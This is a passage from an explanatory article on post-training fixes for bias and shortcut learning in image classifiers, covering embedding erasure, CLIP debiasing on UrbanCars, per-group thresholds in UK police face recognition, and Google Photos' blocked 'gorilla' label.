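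The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find which parts of the image revealed race. Covering any one of nine parts of a chest X-ray made little difference to the models' accuracy, and in most cases a single ninth was almost as good as the whole. Models still recognised race after a filter had removed all but the finest detail, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. With images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, the models still did slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that making medical models "colorblind" by removing such features could be impossible.

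These experiments altered images rather than embeddings, and their models were trained to recognise race. An encoder trained for diagnosis might retain less information about race, and a classifier doesn't necessarily use everything in its embedding. The finding also may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race from heart ultrasound much less accurately than age or sex, did not generalise well between institutions, and seemed to rely on other patient characteristics that differ by race. Such reliance would not make race easier to remove, because removing the information that models use to infer it may also remove signs of disease.

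### When the attribute goes with the label

Removing an attribute can fail even when every classifier is linear. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, which a linear classifier used to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between men and women in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the difference rose to 0.158, erasing about two thirds of the improvement.

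This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns averages over all men and all women. The guarantee is a linear version of demographic parity, and it allows a classifier to treat male and female nurses differently.

He and colleagues showed how serious this conflict can become, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

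Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. A linear score can meet this constraint by no longer distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones, or by depending on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. These are the only two ways whenever the label and the attribute are associated, as He and colleagues prove.

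Both kinds of damage occurred in the experiment. The AUC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and patients with a tube became harder to diagnose than untreated ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. A small neural network diagnosed pneumothorax almost as well as before.

The researchers' alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax, which corresponds to equalised odds instead of demographic parity. After TC-LEACE, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.865, and among patients with the same diagnosis, tubes were no easier to detect than after LEACE. TC-LEACE made little difference on CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated. The choice between the two methods matters most where a group and a label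 are strongly associated, which is also where a classifier is most likely to have learned a shortcut.

An older method, which subtracts the overall average difference between patients with and without the attribute, did worse than either. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network could detect tubes more easily after this subtraction than before it.

### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and most other test sets have only one shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study two at once. They pasted cars onto backgrounds and added an object beside each car. The label is the type of car, either urban (such as sedans and hatchbacks) or country (such as trucks and vans). The backgrounds and objects are also either urban (such as alleys and fire hydrants) or country (such as forest roads and cows).

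In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, and only one matches in 9.5%. Neither matches in the remaining 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 training images, such as one of a sedan on a forest road next to a cow.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut often strengthens the other, as one would expect from standard training. If the background becomes less useful, the object still predicts the label in 95% of the training images, so giving it more weight lowers the loss.

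The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet that few people would have thought to look for. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark affected CLIP too, making it 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on cartons. Pictures of cartons on the web often have such watermarks, including pictures in a dataset used to train some versions of CLIP.

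Most methods that correct CLIP's embeddings struggle with hidden shortcuts, because someone has to name the shortcut first. With FairerCLIP, the developer names it. RoboShot and PRISM use a language model to suggest likely shortcuts from the class names. RoboShot turns the suggestions into directions and uses them to project the embeddings. PRISM generates scene descriptions in which the class and the suspected shortcut vary independently, then learns a projection that makes descriptions indistinguishable if they differ only in the shortcut. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, projects out the shortcut directions without any learning.

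*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on UrbanCars with a frozen CLIP encoder. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the groups where neither the background nor the object matches the car. The first column of figures gives results for a linear head trained on the corrected embeddings, and the second gives results for CLIP scoring the images against written labels.

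| Method | Trained head | Written labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.71% | 0.00% |
| RoboShot | 8.06% | 0.00% |
| PRISM | 3.23% | 1.61% |
| PRISM, given the true shortcuts | 17.74% | 30.65% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 6.45% |
| PRISM-mini, given the true shortcuts | 20.97% | 9.68% |
| FairerCLIP | 8.06% | 58.06% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.18% | 81.18% |

With a trained head, every existing method in the table did worse than no correction. The figures are coarse because the test set has only 500 images, or about 62 per group, according to the 2023 supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Out of 62 images, the uncorrected classifier got about 24 right, while PRISM got about 2 right and PRISM with the true shortcuts got about 11 right. These differences are too large to be explained by chance results on a few images.

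Part of the problem was that the language model couldn't reliably identify the shortcuts. It could predict that trucks often appear on country roads, but not which objects would appear beside the cars, because the researchers had pasted those in. Naming both shortcuts correctly helped, but the corrected classifier still performed worse than the uncorrected one.

### Why naming the shortcuts was not enough

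Mertia and colleagues point to the geometry of the embeddings. They represented each shortcut by a direction derived from text and found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the two. Let u be the background direction and v the object direction, both of length 1. Projecting out u turns v into

v' = v − 0.58u

which has a length of √(1 − 0.58²) = 0.81. So after the background direction is gone, about 81% of the length of the object direction remains, and a head can lean on that instead.

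Projecting out v afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because v and u overlap by 0.58. Suppose an embedding extends by 1 along each direction. After u is projected out, it extends by 0 along u and by 0.42 along v. Subtracting 0.42v removes the rest of the object signal, but it also changes the embedding along u by −0.42 × 0.58 ≈ −0.24, which brings back some of the background signal with the opposite sign. To remove both signals, a developer has to project out the plane that contains u and v.

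Projecting out shortcut directions can delete information that distinguishes the classes. Suppose the direction from country cars to urban cars has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with each of two shortcut directions. Projecting out one shortcut leaves 71% of the distance between the classes, and projecting out the plane that contains both leaves 62%. The variation among cars in other directions remains, so the classes overlap more.

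I think this second kind of damage explains more of PRISM's failure when it was given the true shortcuts, because leftovers from an unnamed shortcut can't be the main problem once both shortcuts are named. Overall accuracy also supports this. PRISM scored 61.49%, or 67.94% with the true shortcuts, while guessing would give 50% and the uncorrected classifier scored 81.18% or 83.87% (the paper gives both figures). If the method had only traded accuracy on the common groups for accuracy on the rare ones, the rare ones would have improved.

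The test may still have been unfair to PRISM. The published examples of the descriptions given to it mostly say "urban car" and "country car". These terms suggest a setting, even though the descriptions are supposed to vary the setting separately. Descriptions with "sedan" and "pickup truck" might have preserved more of the difference between the cars.

Such corrections can still help in some cases. FairerCLIP raised accuracy from 0% to 58.06% when CLIP used written labels, and SEM, a newer method that edits only the text embeddings and needs no named shortcut, reached 61.29%. PRISM also did well on some datasets with a single shortcut, such as BFFHQ, a set of faces labeled by age, where it raised worst-group accuracy with written labels from 37.6% to 87.6%. Results on real groups can be much weaker, as with the two CLIP corrections in NH-Fair that barely narrowed the gap between men and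 women.

### Finding exceptions from similar pictures

Mertia and colleagues' own method uses the encoder's mistakes about similarity. In CLIP's embeddings of UrbanCars, pairs of pictures with the same type of car and the same background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered the average to 0.589, almost as much as changing only the type of car, which lowered it to 0.584.

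A sedan and a truck with very similar embeddings therefore probably share a background, an object or both. One of the two must also be an exception to the shortcut, since forest roads usually go with trucks. The method looks for such pairs without knowing what they share:

1. Select pairs of training images with different labels whose similarity is above a threshold.
2. Select a similar number of pairs with the same label but low similarity.
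3. Learn a linear map that moves the first kind of pair apart and the second kind together, each only up to a set limit.
4. Train a linear head on the mapped embeddings.

The first step selected 986 of the 16 million possible pairs with different labels. Of these 986, 94.8% shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all such pairs. The map has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, while the encoder has roughly 300 million.

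The method works best with both pairs that have different labels and pairs that have the same label. In one test, it reached 83.87% accuracy on the worst group with both kinds, 48.39% with only different-label pairs, and 6.45% with only same-label pairs. The full method also raised overall accuracy, to 90.59%, so the improvement on the worst group didn't come from doing worse on the common groups.

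The method works without anyone naming the shortcut, but it needs some training images that don't follow it. If every sedan in the training set stood in an alley and every truck on a forest road, no pair of images with different labels would share a background. The method also needs reliable class labels. A truck mislabeled "urban" would look very similar to other trucks, and the method would push them apart. Someone also has to choose the thresholds and limits. Mertia and colleagues chose them for each dataset using validation images, which in UrbanCars contain all eight groups in equal numbers. Few developers have such a balanced set for shortcuts they don't know about.

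The choice of encoder mattered about as much as the correction. Without any correction, a linear head on the embeddings of SigLIP, another vision-language model, reached 62.90% accuracy on the worst group. A linear head on the embeddings of DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, reached 80.65%, and the correction added only 3.22 points, or about two more pictures classified correctly. A developer who can switch encoders should try that before designing a correction for CLIP.

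### Corrections for each photograph

Test-time methods go further in avoiding training and intervene only when a photograph arrives. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) changes the picture instead of projecting its embedding. It first uses other models to outline the part that matters for the label, such as the bird. It then slightly alters the rest of the picture, without the bird, until its embedding is equally similar to every written label. Finally, it puts the bird back, and CLIP classifies the result.

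The table compares this with CLIP on its own and with two other test-time methods. BendVLM adjusts the text embeddings separately for each picture.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without correction | 84.4% | 45.3% | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| Orthogonal projection | 86.4% | 61.4% | 87.0% | 71.1% |
| BendVLM | 82.1% | 64.3% | 84.2% | 70.9% |
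| SegDebias | 88.2% | 71.6% | 85.1% | 81.6% |

Neutralising the background worked better than deleting it. When Wu and Cai kept only the bird and blanked the rest of the image, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 56.5%. Filling the background with random noise gave 33.9%, worse than leaving the image unchanged, because even a meaningless background can resemble one label more than another.

The improvement depended on the encoder. With two smaller versions of CLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by about 9 to 11 points, but average accuracy fell by 5 points for one and 8 for the other.

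Altering the background took less than 70 milliseconds per picture on an A100 graphics processor, not counting the time to outline the bird. That is little computation for a hospital with a few hundred scans a day, but an app that receives 100 million photographs a day would need about 80 such processors running around the clock. A projection takes negligible computation.

Vitry and colleagues' method for finding shortcuts can also correct a model at test time by subtracting the suspicious patterns from each embedding. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while subtracting the same number of random patterns lowered it to 43.7%. Vitry and colleagues warn that a pattern may mix a shortcut with useful features, in which case subtracting it removes both.

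With SegDebias, nobody has to name the shortcut, but someone must still say which part of the picture defines the label. That is easy for a bird or hair colour but much harder for "doctor", where the coat, the instruments and the room may all be legitimate evidence. Wu and Cai leave such abstract labels to future work. Outlining also can't separate a shortcut from the object when both occupy the same pixels. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the method could neutralise everything around the lesion, but the lesion would still show the patient's skin tone.

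## Moving the decision threshold

A developer can also change the threshold without changing the embeddings or the scores. This is the easiest patch to apply after training because it involves editing a single number.

Moving the threshold trades false positives against false negatives, but it can't make the scores separate people any better. Suppose a classifier scores four pictures of doctors at 4, 6, 7 and 9, and four pictures of other people at 1, 2, 3 and 5. A threshold of 5.5 misses the doctor with a score of 4, and a threshold of 3.5 labels the person with a score of 5 as a doctor. No threshold gets all eight right, because that doctor has a lower score than that other person, and only a change to the model could reverse their order.

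### A separate threshold for each group

If a single threshold works better for one group than another, the developer can set a separate threshold for each. Hardt, Price and Srebro set out the standard method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The method requires a sample of images with their scores, correct labels and group labels, but not access to the encoder or its training data.

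For each group, the developer calculates the true positive rate and the false positive rate at every possible threshold and plots them against each other as a curve. If only the true positive rates have to be equal, the developer picks a point on each group's curve with the same true positive rate. Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal, so both groups must end up at the same point, but their curves may not meet anywhere useful. The method therefore chooses at random between two thresholds for each image. On average, this gives a point on the straight line between those thresholds' points on the curve, so a group with a better curve can be brought down to a point on the other group's curve.

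An invented example shows how equalising the odds can level down, making a classifier less accurate for one group without improving it for the other. In both groups, the scores of people who are not doctors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Doctors' scores have the same spread, but average 3 in group A and 2 in group B. With a threshold of 1, the classifier finds 84% of the doctors in group B and mislabels 16% of the others. With a threshold of 1.5 in group A, it finds 93% and mislabels 7%. To equalise the odds, the developer could have the software choose a threshold of 0.5 or 2.5 at random, with equal probability, for each picture from group A. Group A's rates then also become about 84% and 16%, while group B's stay the same.

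Equalising only the true positive rates is a less strict requirement. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 would find 93% of its doctors too, but it would mislabel 31% of its non-doctors as doctors.

Both versions require information about a person's group at the time of use. A photo app usually doesn't have it, and guessing the group from the picture introduces new mistakes. Treating groups differently may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. British equality law forbids public bodies to treat people less favourably because of their race, and a court might well apply that to a police system that sets a lower threshold for listing white men as possible suspects than for listing Black men.

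### How a small displacement of scores becomes a large disparity

Using a different threshold for each group is most tempting in face matching. NIST explains that false positives differ between groups there because one group's similarity scores are shifted relative to another's.

Even a modest displacement can greatly change the false match rate, because false matches come from the extreme upper end of the distribution. Suppose the scores from comparing different people are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The table shows the resulting false match rates when both groups have the same threshold.

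| Threshold | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates. A vendor that makes its system safer for both groups can therefore look less fair on a measure based on that ratio.

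The developer could equalise the false match rates by raising the second group's threshold from 4 to 5. If that group's scores for two pictures of the same person average 6, with the same spread, its share of missed matches rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. If its same-person scores are also one point higher, averaging 7, the share rises only from 0.135% to 2.3%, the same as in the first group if that group's same-person scores average 6 and its threshold stays at 4. A separate threshold can fully compensate when all of a group's scores have moved by the same amount, but not when its different-person scores have moved closer to its same-person scores.

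Assigning people to the wrong group undoes much of the benefit. If software that guesses the group is wrong 10% of the time, the second group's false match rate is 0.016%, almost six times the first group's.

Searching a database magnifies the problem, since one search involves many comparisons. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search against 30,000 faces from the person's own group has a 3% chance of at least one false match. With a rate of 43 in a million, the chance is 72%. (This treats the comparisons as independent. NIST cautions that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so they need tests of their own.)

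### The Police National Database

British police have faced this problem. When they have a picture of an unknown person, such as one from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it about 25,000 times a month. The software lists candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. A trained operator looks through them and passes any match to an investigator, who is supposed to seek other evidence before acting.

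The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which covered the software then in use, version 5.5 of a product from Cognitec. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody pictures, which showed Asian, Black and white men and women in equal numbers. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In a further 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

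Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, so the threshold is the main protection for innocent people. The table shows the results at five threshold settings. A match counts as correct if the right person was among the top two candidates and scored above the threshold.

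| Threshold | Correct matches, all | Correct matches, Black men | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
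| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false positives follow much the same pattern as in the invented example. The rate for Black people was about 4 times the rate for white people at a threshold of 0.70, 10 times at 0.75 and well over 100 times at 0.80. The last ratio is imprecise because white people's rate was only 0.04%, with a standard error just as large. The difference between Black women, at 9.9%, and Black men, at 0.4%, is more certain, so the rate for Black people as a whole comes almost entirely from women.

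At 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 1% of the Asian men. The laboratory believes a missed match has little effect on the person in the picture. That is reasonable when the person is a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and then a missed match is a real loss. A threshold of 0.85 looks like the best compromise in this test. Compared with 0.80, it cut the false positive rate for Black women by almost 90% and lowered the overall rate of correct matches by 1.6 percentage points.

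A false positive puts at risk the people whose custody pictures are in the database, not the unknown person in the search picture. The laboratory therefore also estimated whose faces would come up if the people searched for resembled those police arrest but were not in the database. Adding a threshold of 0.70 raised Black women's share of the top candidates from 4% to 9% and lowered white men's from 47% to 29%. Black women were still better off with the threshold, because only 13% of searches then returned anyone. Per 100 searches, wrong candidates who were Black women fell from about 4 to 1.2, and those who were white men from 47 to about 4.

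### The stricter setting that police reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the report was published, according to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, according to the documents. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

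The drop alone is not enough to tell how many useful leads the police lost. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and real searches behaved like those in the test, then about 15% of the people whom police searched for were in the database, and almost three quarters of the searches that had returned someone at the old setting had returned only the wrong people. In that case, the police mostly lost false leads. But street pictures may instead be so much worse than the test pictures that many correct matches score below the higher threshold. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting. Checking a sample of the lost candidates against the outcomes of investigations could have shown which explanation was right.

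Officials have refused to state the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. The laboratory's results suggest that this setting is about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says police inspectors found that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 produced a possible match. This also suggests that police have not returned to the stricter setting.

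Defenders of the lower threshold can point to the human checks that follow. According to Wilding and Boffey, the council's documents show that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. But nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Outside scrutiny came late. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just heard of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

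The human checks also work less well than the official description implies. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

### Replacing the algorithm

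The trade-off in the table is for one old piece of software. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A new encoder can separate faces better, which changing the threshold can't do, but it doesn't necessarily treat groups more equally. When the Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021, its tests found seven times as many correct matches, but still more false positives for women than for men.

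For a new national service, the Home Office chose an algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Scores for the right person ranged from 3,981 to 18,922, while the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm therefore found everyone in the database and returned nobody else, in every group.

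Perfect results hide any displacement that remains, so it helps to compare the two algorithms at settings where both make some mistakes. (The thresholds themselves are on different scales.)

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, all | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positives, all | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| False positives, white | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| False positives, Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
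| False positives, Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| False positives, Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

The differences between groups are much smaller with Idemia's algorithm, and at this threshold they were not statistically significant, though Black women still had the highest rate. With a very strict threshold of 7,727, they also had the most missed matches, at 9.8% compared with 4.7% for Black men. The new algorithm's main advantage is the wide gap between the scores of right and wrong matches, which leaves room for one threshold that suits every group, so nobody needs to know a person's group or treat groups differently.

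This advantage had not reached police forces by late 2026. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can roll out a new algorithm for searching stored images "from next year". It describes the algorithm as "without bias" and doesn't name it, but the Home Office had announced Idemia's algorithm for this purpose. The publication also promises to make independent bias testing a requirement for police technology.

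The claim "without bias" is stronger than the laboratory's evidence supports. The test found no false positives in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, or 19 false positives in 25,000 searches. The evidence is much weaker for a single group. The test included only 60 Black women, and searches using different pictures of the same face tend to succeed or fail together. If we count people instead of searches, the true rate for Black women could be as high as 5%.

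The test pictures were also easier than most that police work with. Faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, although hats and sunglasses were allowed. Bot Mutiny reports that police inspectors found users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The custody pictures can be poor as well. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for forensic face recognition. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, and poor exposure can raise the scores of wrong ones, so the gap between the two sets of scores may shrink or disappear.

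A larger database has a similar effect, because the highest wrong score among 19 million pictures will tend to be higher than among 180,000. If comparisons were independent and the mix of people stayed the same, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test database would become about 19% in one the size of the national database. But the mix would not stay the same. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests that the laboratory used for its estimates and Black women for 1%, while each made up a sixth of the test database. If custody pictures have the same mix as arrests, the real database contains several hundred times as many white men as the test did, but only about six times as many Black women. False positives would then rise most for white men, and the ratio between the groups' false positive rates could be quite different from the one in the test.

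Only a trial with real search pictures and the full database can show which threshold works, and the laboratory did not test how well officers reject wrong candidates. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that officials will monitor the system in use and that police can consider changing its settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. If the new system also returns fewer leads than forces want, they could again press for a lower threshold. At a setting of 2,010, 5% of searches overall produced false positives, but the rate for Black women was 9.1%, close to the old system's rate at 0.80.

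## Blocking a label or a search term

A developer can also set the threshold for one label so high that no score reaches it. The label then never appears, even on pictures of the thing it names. Google blocked the label "gorilla" in 2015, with the same effect.

### Google Photos since 2015

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. In late June the software developer Jacky Alciné posted on Twitter that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". He also asked what sample images Google had used, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, replied within an hour and a half and promised a fix. The first attempt did not work, according to a news report from the time in the AI Incident Database, so Google stopped giving the label to any picture. NDTV's *Google App Mislabels Black People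 as Gorillas* describes the removal as temporary and says it covered both the label and searches for gorillas.

Google also promised longer-term work. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger mentioned better recognition of dark-skinned faces and "words to be careful about in photos of people". The second idea suggests a narrower block that would hide the label "gorilla" only when the picture also seems to show a person, so photos of real gorillas would stay searchable.

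The weakness of a narrower block is that the software has to notice the person, and it may fail to do so in the very pictures where it sees a gorilla. Suppose a classifier gives the label to one in 100,000 photographs of people, and a separate detector misses 2% of people. If the two mistakes are unrelated, one photograph in 5 million gets past the rule. If the detector misses half of the people whom the classifier mislabels, one in 200,000 does. (These numbers are invented.)

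*Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (The Guardian, 2018) reports that Wired tested Google Photos with more than 40,000 animal pictures. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It still found baboons, gibbons and orangutans. Google confirmed to Wired that it had removed the terms from searches and tags because of the 2015 incident.

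In 2023 The New York Times tried four companies' apps on a collection of 44 images.

| App | Search for gorillas | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape | Found most, but hardly any primates |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Similarly mixed results |
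| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing for any animal tried |

Google seems to have widened its block after 2018, when baboons and orangutans still turned up. A test with 44 pictures is weak evidence by itself, but Google spokesman Michael Marconi told the newspaper that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

Apple declined to comment, so the evidence for a block in its app comes from what the app could and couldn't find. Both Apple's and Google's apps could find lemurs, which are primates but less closely related to people than chimpanzees are. An app that can recognise a lemur can probably recognise a chimpanzee too. OneDrive's failure isn't evidence of a block, because it found no animals at all.

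Apple users had noticed the gap earlier. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reports that a search for "gorilla" returned no results from a library that contained pictures of gorillas. *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, reports that "monkey" found nothing while "animals" brought up all the animals, including monkeys. The phone had evidently recognised that the monkey pictures showed animals.

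In 2023, two former Google employees gave a possible answer to Alciné's question about the sample images. They told The New York Times that the training collection had contained too few photographs of Black people, and that Google had asked too few employees to test the feature before its release. PetaPixel's summary of the Times report attributes the first explanation to Google itself, but the Times attributes it only to the former employees. The explanation is plausible, given how a shortage of examples affects training, but outsiders have not been able to examine the data.

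It is unknown whether Google Photos can find a gorilla today. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since 2023, and the search has since changed. In September 2024, Google began to accept searches in everyday language and introduced Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, users without access to Ask Photos can still use classic search. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, but users also complained that Ask Photos couldn't find text within pictures, so it could equally be poor search.

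### What happens to the other labels

Blocking a label or a search term changes which answers the app can give or which searches it accepts. The encoder still turns the photograph into the same embedding, and the next-best label replaces a blocked one.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a person these scores. (They are illustrative.)

| Label | Score | Probability | Probability without "gorilla" |
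|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 3.0 | 40% | – |
| Animal | 2.8 | 33% | 55% |
| Person | 2.6 | 27% | 45% |

With "gorilla" gone, "animal" wins, and the software still misclassifies the person. The new answer is less specific, but it is hardly less insulting.

The result depends on whether the developer blocks the label before or after softmax. The last column shows what happens when the developer deletes the label before softmax, which then divides the whole probability between the other two. If the app displays only labels above 50%, it would have shown nothing before the block and would now show "animal". If the developer instead hides "gorilla" after softmax, "animal" stays at 33% and the user sees no label. Hiding the label after softmax is safer, but only as long as no other wrong label exceeds 50% by itself.

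When a classifier scores each label separately, blocking one doesn't affect the others. With the standard formula, the same three scores become 95%, 94% and 93%, so the app would show all three labels without the block and only "animal" and "person" with it.

*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, by Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, reports a similar problem on an iPhone 8. Apple's software labelled two versions of a picture "People", but it added "Animal" only to the version whose characters had darker skin. Google's Cloud Vision, a labelling service for businesses, also added "Mammals" only to the darker version. In most of AlgorithmWatch's further tests with cartoon characters, tinting the skin dark was enough to make Google's service label a character as an animal.

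A few drawings can't show how often this happens to photographs of people, and a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said that Apple's software had labelled her children "Animal". There is also no sign that a blocked label had scored higher in these pictures. But the example shows that removing "gorilla" and "monkey" from a list leaves other words that can do the same harm.

A complete list of labels to block would be long. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts 20 labels as harmful when a model applies them to a person, including 18 kinds of ape and monkey as well as "cockroach" and "pig", and notes that the list is not final. The study also found that models gave some people harmful labels in every one of their videos, so these mistakes can fall repeatedly on the same people. Alciné reported something similar in 2015, writing that the app made the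 mistake only with pictures of him and one particular friend.

### The ability and the fault can both survive

Some other Google products could recognise gorillas while Photos blocked the label. According to The Guardian, Google Assistant and Cloud Vision identified gorillas correctly in 2018, but Google Lens, an app that identifies objects through a phone's camera, did not.

Lens revealed more in the 2023 test. It suggested a breed when The New York Times showed it a dog, but for a gorilla it gave no name and displayed "visual matches", photographs of other gorillas. To find them, the software must represent gorillas in a way that distinguishes them from most other things.

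This doesn't show whether Google had fixed the original mistake. Lens could match every photograph of a gorilla with other gorillas and still match some photographs of Black people with gorillas. A better test would start with photographs of people and look for apes among the matches, but the newspaper did not report such a test.

There is some evidence that the fault could recur in other products. A person who had worked at Google told the newspaper that, years after the Photos incident, a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing. The camera's software was supposed to tell familiar people from strangers, and Google fixed the problem before users got the feature. This account comes from one unnamed person and doesn't indicate that the camera and the Photos app shared a model, but it does suggest that hiding a word in one product did not prevent a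 similar mistake in another. Google caught the camera's mistake by testing before release, which the former employees said it had done too little of in 2015.

### Blocks at other companies

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, had almost the same problem at about the same time. Its automatic tags included "ape" for a picture of a Black man and "jungle gym" for a photograph of the Dachau concentration camp. The Guardian reports that the company apparently removed "ape" from its vocabulary.

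In 2021 Facebook apologised because its software had asked people who watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates", according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The video had been online for more than a year. Facebook disabled the whole topic recommendation feature while it looked for the cause. This removes every possible insulting topic, including synonyms that blocking a single label would miss, but users also lose all the harmless recommendations.

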